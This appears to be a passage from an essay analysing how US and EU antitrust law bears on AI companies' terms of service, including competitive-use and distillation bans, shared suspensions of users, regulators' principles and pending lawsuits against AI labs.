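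A common ban would also make mistaken suspensions more harmful. Suppose three labs each wrongly suspend one honest heavy user in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. If each lab decides for itself, the chance that an honest university loses access to all three is one in a billion. If a suspension at one applies at all three, the chance is about three in 1,000. Real mistakes are not independent, because the same burst of benchmark traffic could alarm every lab. But if each lab decides for itself, one might still look more carefully and let the university keep its access.

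Labs can't count on the government to excuse them from antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October 2026 that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow development together. They may not need an exemption to share warnings. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the exemption debate suggests.

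### How much competition there is

People who worry about the terms can point to *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), which observes that a handful of companies largely control the chips, cloud services and language models that AI developers need. If all the leading models come with a competitive-use ban, a new developer loses a cheap source of training data. Where a DeWitt clause applies, buyers also lose the comparisons that might lead them to a newcomer.

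The leading labs are also moving into their customers' markets. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes how Anthropic now competes with companies such as Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, warn that labs could use what they learn from business customers to replace them. The labs say they do not train on business customers' data, but Dinneen and Vagle expect the temptation to do so to grow as the labs gain market power.

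As Anthropic enters new markets, its ban on competing products covers more of its customers, some of whom may have spent years fitting their products to Claude.

*Monopolization in Generative AI Market* raises the related concern that the winners in AI will be the companies that already dominate the markets AI depends on, rather than the most innovative ones. It discusses refusals to deal, exclusive contracts and tying (selling one product only to customers who also take another). Much of it is about access to computing power, so it supports a general concern about market concentration better than a case against terms of use.

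On the other side, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, told the Justice Department that current concerns about competition in AI "may be unwarranted". Good evidence supports that view. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all sell strong models, open-weight models are only months behind, and buyers can easily find published comparisons. Providers can also argue that the bans protect investment and safety.

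For bans on distillation, the view that the terms raise little antitrust concern is more persuasive at present, because a start-up can train on the outputs of open-weight models instead. That could change if the developers of open-weight models tightened their licences, or if the US government restricted Chinese open-weight models.

The worry about competing products is better founded. A software company that depends on Claude can't replace it quickly. The company also doesn't copy the model, so the investment argument hardly applies. If one lab stayed well ahead of the others for several years, this part of Anthropic's ban would be the most exposed to an antitrust claim.

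### European law

European Union law has two similar rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between businesses that restrict competition, unless the benefits outweigh the harm and buyers get a fair share of those benefits. It would not apply to a private person's chatbot subscription, because the subscriber is not a business. Article 102 forbids a dominant company from abusing its position.

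A 2022 regulation exempts most contracts between a supplier and a business customer if neither has more than 30 percent of its market. It generally does not cover contracts between competitors, so Anthropic's terms might be exempt when a hospital signs them but not when a rival lab does. It also excludes promises not to compete that last more than five years. A provider could answer that its ban is not such a promise, because the customer is still free to build a rival product without using the service. Losing the exemption would not make the ban illegal, but a court would have to examine the ban's effects.

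EU law gives more weight than American law usually does to the combined effect of similar contracts across a market. In *Delimitis v. Henninger Bräu* (1991), a dispute over a pub's contract to buy beer from one brewery, the EU's highest court said that judges should consider whether many such contracts together kept new brewers out. They should then ask how much the brewery's own contracts contributed. A start-up could similarly argue that competitive-use bans together keep new companies out, without claiming that the providers had agreed on anything.

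Article 102 applies only to dominant companies, and courts presume dominance at a market share of about 50 percent. Its examples of abuse include "limiting production, markets or technical development to the prejudice of consumers", which could fit a competitive-use ban. A company that wanted access to a dominant rival's facilities usually had to show that it could not do business without them, but in 2025 the EU's highest court relaxed this requirement in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. Google had refused to let an Italian app for finding charging stations work with the system. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be an abuse even if the company seeking access could survive without it.

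An AI company's API is a platform for others to use, so a dominant provider that cut off a company like Windsurf would face more antitrust risk in Europe than in the United States. It could still defend itself by showing a genuine security or technical reason for the cutoff.

European law is also stricter about contacts between competitors. It forbids "concerted practices", which can be looser than an agreement, and a single exchange of sensitive commercial information may qualify as one. Labs that shared customer lists to fight distillation would need to be especially careful in Europe. Similar contract terms alone don't prove a concerted practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation for them.

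### Regulators and lawsuits

Competition regulators have set out general principles that bear on these terms. In July 2024 the FTC, the Justice Department, the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. They warned that a few companies might control essential inputs such as chips and data, and that powerful companies could discourage innovation by excluding others. They favoured fair dealing, products that work together, and choice for buyers. The British authority had published its own principles in 2023, including access to key inputs and better information about what models can't do.

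A competitive-use ban fits poorly with the principle of open access to inputs, and a DeWitt clause fits poorly with the principle of informed buyers. But the agencies were stating general principles, not ruling on particular clauses, and the two American agencies have changed leadership since 2024. The FTC's case against Facebook is a better guide to how a regulator might challenge a competitive-use ban, and to how hard such a challenge would be to win.

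Private plaintiffs have brought antitrust cases against AI companies over other kinds of conduct. In *Bryant et al. v. Microsoft Corporation*, the plaintiffs challenge Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. Courthouse News describes a suit by Elon Musk's companies over an exclusive deal between Apple and OpenAI. Both complaints allege a separate market for consumer AI or chatbots. If a court accepted that market definition, a later plaintiff could use it to challenge a consumer chatbot's terms, though it would be less useful against an API's terms.

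In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on September 18, 2026, four subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing with one another to slow AI development. Terms of service differ from such an agreement because they are separate contracts between each company and its own customers. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

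The case may still show how much evidence of an agreement a court requires. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no internal documents and relies on executives' public statements and press reports. If that is enough to satisfy *Twombly*, AI executives would have to be more careful about publicly calling for a common policy on distillation or outside testing.
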